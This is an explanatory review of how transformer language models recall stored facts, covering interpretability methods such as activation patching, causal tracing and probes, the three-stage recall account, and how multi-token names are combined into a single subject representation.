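# Variation in how language models recall facts: relations, subjects and phrasings

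## What is factual recall in a language model, and how can its mechanism be observed?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. For the prompt "The capital of France is", most models rank "Paris" first. The prompt does not contain the answer, so it must come from the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Researchers call this factual recall. They study it partly because anyone who wants to correct an outdated fact by changing a few weights needs to know which ones to change.

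A fact of this kind has three parts: a subject (France), a relation ("capital of") and an attribute (Paris), which the model has to produce. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) set out the best-known account of recall in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. In their account, the model builds up information about the subject, passes along the relation specified in the prompt, and then extracts the attribute. They studied two models, using short English sentences from a single dataset. It is harder to tell whether the account also fits other relations, subjects, wordings, languages and models, and the answers depend a good deal on the methods and prompts used in each experiment.

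### Inside a transformer

Nearly all of this research concerns transformers that produce text from left to right. Such a model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries in GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older models that recur throughout this literature). "The capital of France is" makes five tokens. GPT-2 splits a rarer name, "Pietro Mennea", into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". The two positions that matter most in this report are the last subject token, which ends the subject's name, and the final token, which ends the prompt. In "The capital of France is", these are "France" and "is". The model predicts the answer from the final token's position.

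The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises the vector in a stack of layers. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers and GPT-J has 28. Every layer adds two terms to the vector at each position:

x(layer) = x(previous layer) + attention + MLP

The running total is called the residual stream, and its value at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. Each layer only adds to the stream, so a hidden state is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything earlier components added at that position. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a score for each vocabulary entry, then converts the scores into probabilities.

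The attention term moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes how much weight to give the positions it can read from, then adds a transformed mixture of their vectors to the current one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) term is a small two-layer network that works on each position separately. It has thousands of inner units, or neurons, and many researchers treat it as a kind of lookup table that responds to a pattern in the vector by adding associated information.

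The causal mask allows each position to read only from itself and earlier positions. In "The capital of France is", the vector at "France" can already reflect the words "capital of". In "France has its capital in", it cannot, because the relation comes later, so at that position the model can only gather facts about France in general. Only attention heads move information between positions, so any information about France in the vector at "is" in the first prompt must have come through them, either directly or by way of another token.

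### The instruments

Some methods read a model's internal states and others change them. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these techniques for non-experts, makes the same distinction.

In activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on one prompt, saves a hidden state, then runs a second prompt and overwrites the matching state with the saved one. A change in the answer shows that the answer depends on something in that state. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, patched states from "The capital of Japan is" into the France prompt and counted a patch as successful if the model answered "Tokyo". Across 83 such pairs, which ranged from capitals to verb tenses and chemical symbols, patches at the subject's token in early and middle layers succeeded 90 to 100% of the time, while patches at the final token in those layers succeeded about 2.4% of the time. In late layers the pattern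 reversed in all four models. The country's identity is therefore present at the subject's token in early layers, and it controls the answer only after it reaches the final token. This is evidence about the order of stages, but Agarwal did not identify which attention heads move the information.

Patching results are easy to overinterpret. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that placing a state from a working run into a broken one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer, while placing a state from a broken run into a working one tests whether the original state is necessary. The two tests can disagree. If two heads can each supply "Paris", breaking one of them changes little. Some models also have backup heads that take over when the usual head fails, and by one estimate the compensation is about 70% of the lost contribution.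 Patching also detects only what differs between the two prompts. Swapping France for Japan reveals the parts of the model that handle the country but misses any part that favours capital cities in general, because both prompts need it. The results apply only to the kind of prompt used in the experiment, so a checklist in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) includes repeating the experiment with other prompts, metrics and ways of disrupting the input.

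Causal tracing is a form of patching that needs only one prompt. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. The model first runs normally on the prompt. In a second run, the experimenter adds random noise to the input vectors of the subject, which usually ruins the answer. A third run keeps the noise but restores one state from the first run, at one position and one layer, and the resulting rise in the probability of "Paris" measures that state's effect. Across 1,000 facts in the largest GPT-2 model, the noise cut the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%, and restoring a single middle-layer state at the last subject token recovered much of the loss. The restored state contains everything that earlier layers wrote into it, so a strong effect at layer 15 does not show that layer 15 looked up the fact. *Towards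 Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of disruption and metric can also change the outcome.

In attention knockout, Geva and colleagues blocked the final token from attending to chosen earlier positions, in every head of several neighbouring layers at once, and measured how far the answer's probability fell. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered it by up to 60%. The method shows where and when necessary information travels, but not what that information is. It can also miss a route, because the information may already have crossed in an earlier layer. Geva and colleagues reduced this problem by blocking windows of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. In these models, blocking the first token of a prompt harms the prediction whatever that token is. When the experimenters left it unblocked, the 60% drop shrank to 40%.

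The logit lens takes the model's last step, which converts a vector into word scores, and applies it to a hidden state from an earlier layer. At the final token, this shows at which layer "Paris" becomes the highest-scoring word. Direct logit attribution applies the same step to the output of one component. Because the residual stream is a sum, the final score for "Paris" is also a sum, apart from some rescaling, and each head and MLP layer contributes a share. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) splits a single head's share further by the token it read from, so that part of its contribution to "Paris" can be attributed to "France" and another part to "capital". The conversion to word scores is only approximate, and it is least reliable in early layers. Direct logit attribution also counts only direct effects, so a head that passes something essential to a later head,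 which then writes "Paris", may get no credit.

Linear probes are another way to read hidden states. A probe is a simple classifier, essentially a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, that a researcher trains to predict a property such as a country's continent. If it succeeds, the property is present in an easily readable form, but the model may not use it. Showing that the model does use it requires an intervention. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) notes that a probe can also learn the task on its own and so overstate what the network contains. Researchers guard against this with control tasks or by limiting how much the probe can learn.

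### The datasets and their filters

Three connected datasets supply the prompts for much of this work. The oldest is ParaRel, which Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) published in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. The team built it to test whether a model gives the same answer to different wordings of a question. It covers 38 relations with 328 templates, which are sentences with a slot for the subject, and each relation has 2 to 20 of them. The team started with one template per relation from an earlier benchmark, then added correct paraphrases from an automatically built collection, wordings found by searching Wikipedia, and others written by hand. The study tested an older type of model that fills in a blank, and it limited the models to the known answers for each relation, which makes the task easier than open completion.

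Meng and colleagues derived CounterFact from ParaRel to test edits to a model's facts. Each of its 21,919 records pairs a true fact with a false replacement. A record has one main prompt, two rewordings, and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects that share the original answer. If the true fact is that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, a neighbouring subject might be the Louvre. A study of recall needs only the true facts and their prompts.

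The third is the LRE set, which Hernandez and colleagues built to test linear relational embeddings. These embeddings map a subject's hidden state to the state that predicts the attribute. The set has 47 relations and about 11,000 subject–answer pairs. Twenty-six of the relations are factual, and the others concern common sense, language and social bias. Most of the factual ones come from CounterFact, so agreement between results on the two sets is weaker confirmation than it would be if they didn't overlap. One of the templates is "The capital of {} is". The relations range in size from 24 pairs (countries and their capitals) to 994 (people and their mothers). *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) draws on the set for a factual-recall benchmark.

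Researchers usually discard the prompts a model gets wrong before they look inside it, because there is no recall to study where the model fails. Geva and colleagues worked with 1,209 correct prompts for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J. Chughtai and colleagues used a small handwritten dataset and a looser rule, which required only that the right answer be among the ten highest-scoring tokens. Such filters remove many examples, and they remove far more from some relations than from others. GPT-J answered 4,652 of the 9,696 factual examples in the LRE set correctly. It was right about the capitals of all 16 countries that remained after eight were used as worked examples in the prompt, but about the fathers of only about 206 of 991 famous people. Comparing those two relations therefore means comparing nearly all the capitals with roughly the best-known fifth of the fathers. Some of the remaining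 answers may also be lucky guesses, which the filter does not remove.

Most studies also check only the first token of the answer. This is harmless for "Paris" but less so for people's names. The 962 different mothers in the LRE set share 380 first tokens in GPT-J's vocabulary, so a model can pass with the wrong surname. LLaMA-13B, a later model, splits years into digits, and every president's birth year in the set begins with "1", so the first token can't distinguish them. Elazar and colleagues avoided the problem by removing every answer that was not a single token for all their models, which left 26,813 subject–answer pairs.

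### Three senses of "the same mechanism"

Two acts of recall can share a mechanism in three senses. They may go through the same stages in the same order. They may use the same kinds of component for each stage, such as MLP layers for one stage and attention heads for another. Or they may use the same individual components, such as particular heads and neurons. The three prompts below, given to an invented model with 24 layers, show how two acts of recall can share a mechanism in one sense but not another. All three prompts lead to "Paris".

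| Stage, in order | "The capital of France is" | "The seat of France's government is" | "Which city is France's capital? It is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about France build up at its token | MLP layers 3 and 4 | MLP layers 6 and 7 | MLP layers 3 and 4 |
| The requested relation reaches the final token | Layer 9, head 2 | Layer 11, head 5 | Layer 9, head 2 |
| "Paris" becomes the top answer | Layer 16, head 7 | Layer 18, head 1 | MLP layer 19 |

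The first two prompts have the same order of stages and use the same kinds of component, but they share no individual components. Editing MLP layers 3 and 4 to change the first answer could therefore leave the second as "Paris". The question in the last column shares more individual components with the first prompt than the "seat of government" wording does, but it ends with a different kind of component. One researcher could report that all three prompts work the same way and another that they work differently, and both would be right about what they measured. Attention knockout over a window of layers mostly gives evidence about the order of stages, while direct logit attribution can identify individual heads.

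In real models, overlap between individual components is a matter of degree. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared prompts that give examples with prompts that give an instruction, on tasks that included country capitals. On average, 73% of the attention heads it tied to a task appeared in both prompt styles. The measured overlap also depends on how finely researchers divide the model. They often describe a mechanism as a circuit, a subset of a model's components and connections that they take to carry out a task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), whole MLP layers made up most of the overlap between circuits for different tasks, while attention heads tended to be more specific to a task. Two circuits that share an MLP layer may still share few of its neurons.

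Even when two prompts use the same head, the computation may differ. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced circuits for one prompt at a time on a task where the model must work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. The models reused components across languages, but the signals between those components often differed. Heads also received different signals when the format of an English sentence changed. The task involves no stored facts, so the finding may not carry over to recalling capitals, but it is a reason not to assume that prompts with matching heads share a computation.

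## What is the standard account of how a fact is recalled?

The standard account comes from two papers. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, and traced the recall of facts to middle MLP layers at the last subject token. In 2023, Geva and colleagues described a sequence of three steps by which information gets from there to the end of the prompt. Researchers still start from that sequence. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) calls it an "influential account", and *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) says that a "canonical picture has emerged".

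### Tracing facts to the middle layers

One of Meng and colleagues' prompts was "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle". On average, adding noise to the subject lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single hidden state at the last subject token, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring states at the final token in the last layers also had strong effects, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from them.

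The team restored only the outputs of MLP layers, or only those of attention layers, to see which had supplied the information. Restoring any one layer's output had almost no effect, which suggests that the information builds up over several layers, so they restored about ten at a time. At the last subject token, restoring the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

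They then restored a hidden state at the last subject token while keeping that token's MLP layers at their noisy values. States from the lowest layers lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of theirs. An early state apparently helps only if later MLP layers can process it. Freezing the attention layers in the same way did not produce this pattern.

From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that each middle MLP layer takes in a representation of the subject and adds memorized properties of that subject. Attention in higher layers then copies the accumulated information to the final token. They also conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact, and tested this with ROME, a method that edits the weights of one such layer.

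These results about position and kind of component are averages over many facts, and some individual facts looked different. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows" rather than "Player". The model's recall that Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters in Tokyo did not depend on the word "Electric". Two larger models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, showed a similar overall pattern to GPT-2 XL, but attention in the first layers at the last subject token mattered more in them.

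### From "Beats Music" to "Apple"

One of Geva and colleagues' examples is "Beats Music is owned by", which both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J complete with "Apple". The last subject token is "Music" and the final token is "by".

The team began with attention knockout. Preventing the final token from attending to the subject lowered the prediction's probability by up to 60%, and preventing it from attending to the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35 to 45%. The drop for the relation came from earlier layers, so information about the relation reaches the final token before information about the subject does. In GPT-2, most of the subject information comes from the last subject token. The prediction usually survived when the other subject tokens were blocked, but blocking the last one typically lowered the probability by 50 to 100%.

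The account starts with subject enrichment, in which early MLP layers add information about Beats Music to the vector at "Music". This information can only be general associations with Beats Music, because "owned by" comes later in the sentence.

To measure enrichment, Geva and colleagues collected Wikipedia paragraphs about each subject and kept the less common words, which gave more than 1,000 tokens per subject. They then applied the logit lens to the vector at the last subject token and counted how many of its 50 highest-scoring tokens were in the collection. This share, which they call the attributes rate, rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", the high-scoring tokens included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". The rate was much lower for the input vectors of the subject's name. In GPT-2, even the token with the highest rate in each name averaged only 19.3%. The attributes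 rate is a loose measure, because it counts any word that appears in the collected text about the subject, even if the model couldn't state a fact linking the two.

The team then removed the outputs of ten consecutive layers at the last subject token. Removing early MLP outputs in GPT-2 cut the attributes rate by about 88%, while removing attention outputs cut it by less than 30%. For Beats Music, one of the neurons that contributed most to the subject's vector was in layer 20 and promoted words including "Apple", "iPod" and "cloud".

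Relation propagation brings information about "owned by" to the final token. It seems to take several layers, since blocking attention to the relation tokens in a single layer of GPT-2 made no clear difference. The relation tokens need little processing. Replacing their vectors with versions from very early layers disrupted later steps less than doing the same to the subject's vectors. The team also used gradients to estimate how much each token's vector contributes to the score for "Apple" at each layer. "Owned" mattered only in the first few layers, while the subject's tokens mattered until much later. By the last layer, almost all the contribution came from "by".

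In attribute extraction, attention heads at "by" read from the enriched vector at "Music" and extract "Apple". Geva and colleagues converted the combined output of each layer's heads at the final token into word scores, and counted an extraction event when the top-scoring word matched the model's prediction. At least one event occurred in 68.2% of GPT-2's predictions and 76.7% of GPT-J's, hence the often-repeated figure of about 70%.

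The heads do more than copy a word that already stands out in the subject's vector, where the answer ranked about 1,000th on average at the time of an extraction event. Enrichment still matters, because feeding the heads an earlier version of that vector reduced the extraction rate by up to half. Some heads also hold part of the fact in their own weights. In 30.2% of GPT-2's extraction events, the weights of at least one head linked a token of the subject to the answer, as one head did for "iPod" and "Apple". Meng and colleagues had described attention as copying what the MLP layers recalled, but this result indicates that attention heads also store some of the knowledge.

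Later studies have repeated parts of this work on newer models, and subject enrichment has held up fairly well. *The Intrusion Pathway* covered five models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and found that MLP outputs at the subject's position favoured that subject's attributes over those of another subject. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, found that the subject's vector is usually ready by the early to middle layers, though the routes that produce it skip some layers and have backups. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, confirmed that early MLP layers are important in GPT and LLaMA models, but found that early attention contributed more in models based on Qwen. The separation between relation and subject is less certain, because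 attention knockout in *Paths Not Taken* (2025) placed the transfer of both in layers 10 to 20.

### The predictions without an extraction event

In about 32% of GPT-2's predictions and 23% of GPT-J's, no layer's attention output ranked the answer first, so it is unclear what produced the answer. These cases are not evidence against the order of the stages, because an extraction event shows only which kind of component extracted the answer.

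MLP layers at the final token explain some of the predictions that had no attention event. When Geva and colleagues applied the same test to MLP outputs in GPT-2, they found an event in 31.3% of predictions, most of which also had an attention event. They report 10.2% for cases with only an MLP event, but it is unclear whether this is a share of all predictions or of those with an MLP event. If it is a share of all predictions, MLP layers explain about a third of the predictions without an attention event; otherwise they explain about a tenth. That leaves between 22 and 29% of GPT-2's correct predictions with no layer in which the attention output or the MLP output ranked the answer first.

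Chughtai and colleagues showed that several components can each raise the score of the right answer, giving it the highest total. The answer can therefore come out on top overall without ranking first in any single component's output. The extraction test would miss this because it examines one layer's output at a time.

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, describe a different final step, in which attention heads carry "France" itself to the final token and a late MLP layer there turns it into "Paris". Their main experiments used GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, with 15 countries and 15 wordings. At the final token, the country's name became prominent at layer 9 and the capital overtook it at layer 10. A head that mainly promotes "France" would not register as an extraction event, so this process could explain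 some of the missing cases. The two accounts overlap, though, because one of the two heads that carried the country's name also promoted the capital directly, much as Geva and colleagues would predict.

When the final token could not read the subject's tokens at all, 30.2% of GPT-2's prompts still had an extraction event. Information about the subject may have reached the final token through the words in between, or the relation alone may have been enough to favour the answer. The 68.2% is therefore not an exact count of the cases in which heads read the answer from the subject's vector. It supports the claim that attention is the most common route in GPT-2, but not that it is the only one.

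### Does the relation come first in other models?

Agarwal tested four models on eight families of prompts and provides the strongest recent evidence for a common order of stages. The basic experiment takes the final token's hidden state from a donor prompt and patches it into a receiving prompt, at every other layer.

In relation transfer, the two prompts share a subject. The receiving prompt is "The capital of France is" and the donor is "The official language of France is". If the model answers "French", the copied state controls which relation the model applies. In entity transfer, the swap of Japan for France described earlier, the prompts share a relation. An answer of "Tokyo" shows that the copied state controls which country the answer is about. ("Entity" is Agarwal's word for the subject, which in some families is a verb or a chemical element.) The onset of each kind of transfer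 is the first layer where its success rate exceeds 40% and stays above 40% at the next tested layer.

| Model | Layers in model | Relation onset | Entity onset | Gap | Gap with a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 | 12 | 4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 | 16 | 10 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 | 10 | 6 |

The relation takes control 10 to 16 layers before the entity does, a gap of 31 to 44% of the model's depth. The size of the gap depends heavily on the threshold, as the last column shows, but the relation came first in every model at all four thresholds from 20 to 50%.

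In relation transfer, the answer "French" could simply have been copied from the donor prompt, since it is also that prompt's own answer. Agarwal tested this with a wrong-entity control, which used "The official language of Japan is" as the donor and kept "The capital of France is" as the receiving prompt. Copying would now produce "Japanese". "French" is not the normal answer to either prompt, so it must come from applying the donor's relation to the receiver's country. At the best layer in each model, 79 to 86% of patches gave this combined answer and no more than 11% copied the donor's answer.

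The both-change test uses the same France and Japan pairing to track the competition across layers. "Paris" means the patch changed nothing, "French" means the relation dominated, and "Japanese" means the entity dominated. The relation dominated most often in the middle layers and the entity in the late ones. In every model, the switch came within two layers of the entity onset. Random vectors almost never produced either result.

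The late results are harder to interpret because a late hidden state that changes the answer to "Tokyo" might contain the country, Japan, or might already contain "Tokyo". Even late hidden states taken from unrelated prompts replaced the answer with their own in more than 90% of cases. Agarwal's experiments therefore support the order of stages, but they cannot show whether attention heads extract the attribute or an MLP layer converts the country into its capital.

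Word order is another possible complication. All eight templates listed in Agarwal's appendix have the form "The capital of {X} is", with the relation before the subject, unlike "Beats Music is owned by". The model has therefore always processed the relation by the time it reaches the subject, and this alone might let the relation affect the model's computation earlier.

Wang, Whyte and Xu (2024), in *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, found the same order in prompts that put the subject first, such as "Given France, the capital of this country is". They added noise to either the subject or the relation and used causal tracing at the final token. In Mistral-7B, restoring states from layers 4 to 15 helped only when the relation was noisy, while restoring states from layer 16 onwards helped in both cases. Llama-2-7B showed the same order.

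They also ran a test much like Agarwal's both-change test, using ten relations. They transplanted the final token's states, from the first layer up to a chosen stopping point, into a prompt with a different subject and relation. When the transplant stopped between layers 9 and 17, the model applied the transplanted relation to the new subject in 82 to 91% of cases. When it continued into layers 18 to 32, the model usually gave the original prompt's answer.

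When Wang and colleagues switched to wordings that put the relation first, the relation still led, but by less. One would expect the opposite if Agarwal's word order had created the gap. Geva and colleagues also found that subject information reached the final token in the same layers with both word orders.

The one direct disagreement concerns grammatical tasks, such as giving a word's past tense or comparative form, where Wang and colleagues found that the subject's effect at the final token appeared before the relation's. Agarwal's eight families include both tasks, and only three (capitals, official languages and chemical symbols) concern facts about the world. The measurements may explain the difference, because a restored state can raise an answer's probability well before a patched state can change the answer. Running both tests on the same grammatical prompts would settle the matter.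 Until then, the evidence for a common order is better for facts about the world than for grammar.

Agarwal's conclusions are also limited to models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters and prompts that are short sentences with a blank at the end, with only 12 to 33 items in each family. They have not been tested on ordinary questions, long contexts or free-form reasoning. The layer numbers differ too much between models to serve as a general guide.

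Even a small addition to a short prompt can require changes to the three-step account. Niwa and colleagues studied prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the answer depends on the year, in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Attention knockout showed that information about the year reaches the subject's tokens in the early to middle layers and reaches the final token directly from the middle layers onwards. When the team copied the last subject token's state from a prompt about one year into a prompt about another, the models favoured the first year's answer more and the second year's less, while answers for other years barely changed. In these prompts, enrichment produces a subject vector that already favours the club for that year, rather than a general list of Ronaldo's clubs from which the relation selects one. The direct route adds a further step, in which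 MLP layers near the end of the model turn the year into a preference for one club. The models used both routes for most prompts.

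## How does a model turn a name of several tokens into one subject?

Information about a subject gathers at the last token of its name, but that token rarely identifies the subject by itself. Llama-2 splits "Eiffel Tower" into "E", "iff", "el" and "Tower", and many other names end in "Tower". None of GPT-2's four tokens for the sprinter Pietro Mennea identifies him either. Tokens that are familiar names also belong to other people. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but that doesn't mean someone called Michael Duncan did. Capitalization can also change the split. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* that Llama-2 splits "Hawaii" into two tokens but "hawaii" into four.

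The model therefore has to combine the tokens of a name before it can add the right facts. Researchers call this detokenization, a term Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022 to describe what the first layers of their own language model did. They found early neurons that respond to the last token of a split word, a famous person's name or a compound word. One example was "Libertarian", split into "Libert" and "arian" (recounted in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025). Such neurons suggest that early layers recognize whole words and names, but they don't show how the model combines the tokens or whether factual recall depends on it.

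### Joining an athlete's name, then looking up the sport

In *Fact Finding*, a series of posts by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) studied in detail how a model recalls one narrow kind of fact, the sport an athlete plays. They used Pythia 2.8B, an openly available model, and 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. Each prompt gave Tiger Woods and golf as an example and continued with a line such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". To reduce the number of lucky guesses, the team kept only athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%.

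One attention head in layer 16 did much of the extraction, mostly by reading from the last token of the athlete's name. The team turned this head's weights into a simple classifier for the three sports and applied it to the hidden state at that token. The classifier was right for 98% of athletes at layer 16 and about 90% as early as layer 6, so most of the lookup happens in the first few layers.

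The next experiments removed parts of the model to see which ones the lookup needed. Replacing the attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with their averages lowered accuracy only slightly, but removing attention in layer 0 or layer 1 (the first two layers) ruined it. The words before the name also mattered little. With both those words and the later attention removed, the classifier still reached 85% accuracy at layer 6, and up to 94% when the team included more layers. Guessing among the three sports would give 33%.

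These results add a step before subject enrichment. Attention in the first two layers copies information from the earlier name tokens to the last one, and MLP layers 2 to 6 then turn the combination into a vector from which the sport is easy to read. For two-token names, the combination is close to the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname. A probe trained on that sum identified the sport correctly only about half the time.

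This is good evidence about the order of stages and the kinds of component involved, though it comes from one relation in one model, with three possible answers.

### The search for the neurons responsible

The Google DeepMind team also tried to explain how the neurons in those five MLP layers perform the lookup, but describes this part of the project as mostly a failure. In the simplest explanation it considered, a neuron responds only when "Michael" and "Jordan" are both present and then adds every fact the model has stored about Michael Jordan. Each neuron could do this for several athletes, and each athlete would have several neurons.

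Three experiments contradicted this. First, cutting the connections between MLP layers damaged the predictions, especially when the connections came from layer 2. If each neuron worked directly from the joined name, the layers would not depend on one another. Second, the team removed neurons one at a time and tested nine facts about Michael Jordan. The effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated, though under this idea the same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. Third, the neurons that fed the extraction head typically did only about 23% of the combining themselves and relied on earlier neurons for the rest.

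The team then considered a two-part process in which early MLP layers would scramble the joined name into a vector unlike that of any other name, so that "Michael Jordan" no longer resembled "Michael Smith", and later layers would look up facts for the scrambled vector. Most of the MLP layers did make names that share a part less alike. But a purely scrambled vector would contain no readable information about the sport, and a probe got fairly steadily better at reading the sport from layer to layer, with a larger jump between layers 4 and 5. The early MLP layers also produced larger outputs for known athletes than for unfamiliar combinations of the same first names and surnames, so they already responded differently to names the model had learned. A looser version, in which scrambling and lookup overlap, fits the results but is very hard to disprove.

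One neuron, in layer 5, did have a fairly clear role. It responded more to baseball players than to other athletes, and removing it raised the model's average error on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. Even this neuron responded to unrelated text, such as the word "External" in "External Links".

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026), a later study of a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, found neurons that were much more specific to single subjects. The researchers gave the model prompts about 200 popular subjects, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". For each subject they picked the MLP neuron that responded most strongly and consistently at the last subject token, and 99% of these neurons were in layers 0 to 5. Multiplying the activation of Barack Obama's neuron by −3 reduced a score for recall of facts about Obama from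 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. By their criteria, 131 of the 200 neurons had an effect specific to their own subject.

Yona and colleagues also tried to supply a subject that the prompt never named. They replaced the name in a question with "X", gave that position the average hidden state of many subjects, and switched on one or a few of a single subject's neurons. A correct answer appeared in the top five tokens for 63.3% of the 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present. The figure was 1.8% with another subject's neurons or with none switched on. A single neuron was nearly always as good as several. The 63.3% is probably somewhat too high, because they chose the best activation strength separately for each subject.

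The experiments show that one neuron can push the model towards a particular subject, but they don't show that it joins the name's tokens. It could be responding to a combination made by earlier neurons, which would be compatible with the Pythia results. Multiplying an activation by −3 is also a stronger intervention than switching the neuron off, since it writes the opposite of the neuron's usual output into the residual stream. The neuron may therefore not be necessary. The effects were weaker and less consistent in most of the other six models, which included Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, so there is little reason yet to expect one neuron per subject in general.

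### Token erasure

If the last subject token represents the whole name, its hidden state might contain a record of the tokens before it. Feucht and colleagues tested this in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. They trained linear probes on ordinary text to predict the current token, the next one, or one of the three before it from a hidden state. They then applied the probes to CounterFact prompts that the models answered correctly (5,063 prompts for Llama-2-7b).

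At most positions, the probes could still recover the current and previous tokens after the early layers, but at the last subject token their accuracy fell sharply. In "Star Wars", for example, the probes soon failed to recover either word from the state at "Wars", but their accuracy did not drop this way at "Star". Accuracy also fell sharply at the last tokens of names in Wikipedia articles and of ordinary words that the tokenizer splits, such as "northeastern". Feucht and colleagues call this token erasure and suggest that the model overwrites the separate tokens as it forms a representation of the whole.

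They turned the pattern into a score for any sequence of n tokens:

score = [δ(last, 0) + Σ ±δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n)

Here δ(t, i) is the drop between layers 1 and 9 in a probe's probability for the correct token, where the probe reads the state at position t and predicts the token i places away. The first term is the drop for the last token in the sequence. The sum covers the two tokens before each position in the sequence, adding the drop for tokens inside the sequence and subtracting it for those outside. Llama-2 splits "Calgary" into "Cal", "g" and "ary". The full name scores well because the erasure stays within it, but "g" plus "ary" is penalized because the state at "g" also loses information about "Cal", which is outside that sequence.

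The score is a poor detector of whole words and names. In 500 Wikipedia articles, it picked out about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b, of which 44.9% were split words or names. It found fewer than 2% of the split words in the text. For Llama-3-8b, only 5% of the sequences were split words or names, although some others were plausible units such as "gold medalists".

Erasure is also indirect evidence, because a linear probe can fail either when the model has deleted the information or when it has stored the information in a form that a probe trained on ordinary tokens can't read. The results show that something distinctive happens at the last token of a name in the early layers, but they don't identify the components responsible.

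### What attention and the MLP layers contribute

Kamoda and colleagues looked in GPT-2's weights for the step that joins a name's tokens, without running the model on any text. They split each first-layer head's attention scores into six parts that depend on the tokens, their positions, or both. The part that depends only on the two tokens has the form e₁We₂, apart from rescaling, where e₁ and e₂ are the tokens' starting vectors and W comes from the head's weights. In one head, the earlier tokens that score highest for "Jackson" are "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". In another, "Liber" scores highest for "tarian". The parts that depend on position give nearby tokens higher scores. Together, these parts make the first layer tend to connect the pieces of a name, but the weights alone can't show how later layers use this connection.

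The MLP layers then seem to help build a representation of the whole name, and there is some evidence that recall depends on this step. In *From Tokens to Words* (2024), Kaplan, Oren and colleagues split words that Llama-2-7B normally reads as one token, so that "cats" became "ca" and "ts". For 93.2% of the split words, the state at the last piece came closest to the original word's vector in at least one layer. When they split country names in the prompt "The capital of [country] is", the model answered 88% correctly. Removing the few MLP outputs that promoted the country's name cut this to 41%, compared with 74% when they removed the same number at random. Recalling the capital evidently depends on rebuilding the country's name, at least when a name that is normally one token has been split.

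Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, also used artificially split words but separated the two contributions more cleanly. They measured success by comparing the state at the last piece with the state for the unsplit word, near the end of the network. Some splits work much better than others. In Llama-2-7B, "po" plus "or" produces a state close to that of "poor", while "err" plus "or" does not come close to "error".

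Those two words share their last piece, so any difference at "or" must come through attention to the earlier piece. Busigin and Pinter tested about 6,400 such pairs by copying the attention output at the last piece from the successful word into the failed one. At layer 1, the second layer, this moved the failed word's state 53% of the way to a successful representation of the other word. A similar test on ordinary phrases that share a last word, such as "the cat" and "a cat", gave only about 6%.

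They then used pairs that share their first piece, such as "fo" plus "lder" and "fo" plus "od". Copying the attention output now had almost no effect (1%), because the earlier piece was the same in both words. Copying the layer 1 MLP output closed 53% of the gap. Attention therefore brings in a signal about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the current piece. Busigin and Pinter found that attention and the MLP had the same roles in twelve models from eight families.

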